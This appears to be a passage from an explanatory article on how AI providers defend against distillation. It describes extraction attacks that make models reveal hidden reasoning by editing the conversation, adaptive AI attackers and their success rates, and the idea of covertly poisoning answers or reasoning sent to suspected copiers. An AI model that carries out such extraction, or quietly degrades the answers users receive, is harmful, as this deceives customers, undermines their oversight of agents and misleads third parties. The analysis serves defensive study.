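The advice could also affect many honest customers. The agencies' warning signs include traffic on the scale of a large enterprise and new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A start-up that has just launched a popular product would match both. If the provider altered its answers, the start-up might pass the errors on to its own customers. Three months before the advice, after the outcry over Fable 5's hidden safeguards, Anthropic had told its users in a statement that Willison reproduced that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place".

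### Withholding, blocking and charging

Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their defenses that autumn. Neither company shows users a model's full reasoning, and both put much of their effort into preventing copiers from extracting it. Two news reports on these accounts give the results of experiments on how useful the full reasoning is to a copier: Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026, in Chinese) on Anthropic's, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026, in Japanese) on OpenAI's.

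| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, programming (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Withholding the reasoning still hurt OpenAI's student models after some reinforcement learning, the kind of training that reportedly undoes poisoning. But the cybersecurity scores come from tests that let the student reason at great length. When OpenAI allowed much less reasoning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on full reasoning, 18.0% to 13.6%.

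Providers send the model's reasoning to developers in encrypted form, and the developers' software returns it with the next request so the model can continue its work. Copiers had learned to make models reveal this reasoning by changing the conversation around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes one such operation, which began in early July. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 of these requests on July 24 and 25 alone. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot AI.

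Both companies now tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server returns an error if someone has edited the earlier conversation, unless the developer chooses to continue without the reasoning. The rule covers all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning when the earlier conversation changes.

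Anthropic also uses classifiers to block extraction attempts, and Xu Chao reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

Charging for blocked attempts makes a good filter much more effective. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 1 in 500 succeeds. If blocked attempts are free, the copier pays 5 cents for each piece of reasoning it extracts. If every attempt is charged, it pays $25 on average. An honest customer whose requests all cost about the same would lose at most about $1 of every $1,000 to mistaken blocks. A jailbreaker who needs a single answer may still find $25 cheap, but a copier needs many answers and would pay that much for each.

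Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### How well the open measures work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The figure seems to cover only reasoning, because Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". Copiers can still collect ordinary answers, and they can ask a model to invent the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek did. A provider can measure only the copying it detects, so copying that evades detection would look like a further decline.

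OpenAI tested its defenses against AI attackers that saw only what an outside user sees and could adapt after each reply. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* appeared on November 20, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports the average success rates from it.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
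| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If copiers did as well as the attackers in the test, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,600 times under the old safeguards and 32 times under the new ones. Real copiers may find methods that the test attackers didn't. Both the model and its safeguards differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. OpenAI gave no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how much the improvement hurt honest users.

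Some of the drawbacks are already clear. Many programs shorten or edit earlier parts of a conversation for legitimate reasons, and their developers now have to change the programs or accept slower and more expensive answers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, ideally before the agent does something destructive. This is a good objection to withholding the reasoning and an even better one to poisoning it, because customers who read altered reasoning may believe they are already monitoring the agent, while those who can't see the reasoning know they need another way to do so.

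### What altered answers would add

Neither Xu Chao nor Nihon Jiji Shimbun mentions altered answers among the two companies' measures. The best reason to add them is that a ban alerts copiers that they need another account. If a provider left a detected account open and quietly spoiled the answers sent to it, the copier might keep collecting useless data until it found the problem in quality checks. Meanwhile, the copier would lose time and money, and the provider could study the rest of the network.

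This helps only with copiers that the provider has already detected. To spoil the data of those it has missed, the provider would have to alter everyone's answers, as antidistillation sampling does. Altering answers only for suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but resellers mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. On a network like the one with 20,000 accounts, those customers would get spoiled answers too.

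Altering answers would also change the provider's incentives. Xu Chao reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing copiers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. A provider that altered the answers instead could keep charging for them, so it would have less reason to correct false positives. Customers who learned of the policy would have good reason to suspect it of deliberately selling them bad answers.

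Poisoned answers that corrupt a copied model could also harm people who never dealt with the provider. If the copier released its model publicly, a hospital or a small software company might use it without knowing where its training data came from, and any errors the provider planted could end up in their work.
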